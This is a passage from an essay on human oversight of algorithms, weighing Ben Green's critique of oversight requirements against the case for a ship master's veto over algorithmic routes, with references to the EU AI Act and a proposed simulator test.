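In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, reviewed 41 policies and argued that people generally can't perform the oversight the policies expect of them. They may accept bad recommendations and override good ones. Requiring oversight can then make matters worse, because it makes a flawed system look safe and helps an agency justify using it. When the system causes harm, the agency can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the mistake.

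Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives could then review the plan and reject it.

Some of the evidence from shipping and retail supports Green. The master of the *El Faro* did not use his authority to turn away, and the retail merchants often used theirs badly. A supplier also uses oversight the way Green describes when it answers every concern about its routes by pointing to the master's final decision.

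A human veto can still be useful alongside other safeguards. Article 14 describes oversight as particularly important for risks that persist after the Act's other requirements, including accuracy and good data, have been applied. A master also has advantages over many of the officials in Green's study, such as long training, a view of the sea and a personal stake in the ship's safety. Removing the veto would take away the crew's last defence against a bad route.

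Regulators can also disregard a veto that exists only on paper. In one of its examples, the European Commission treats a ride-hailing platform's AI system as high-risk even though "human oversight exists formally". The algorithm determines drivers' pay, and appeals rarely change the result.

This reply defends a veto that works, so Green's demand for evidence still applies. A shipping company could meet part of that demand by testing its masters in a simulator on routes with hidden dangers. If they rejected all 60 of 60 such routes, the company could be fairly confident that they would miss no more than about 5%. But masters in a simulator don't risk losing a contract by going around a storm, so the company would also need to show how it had treated masters who refused routes on real voyages.
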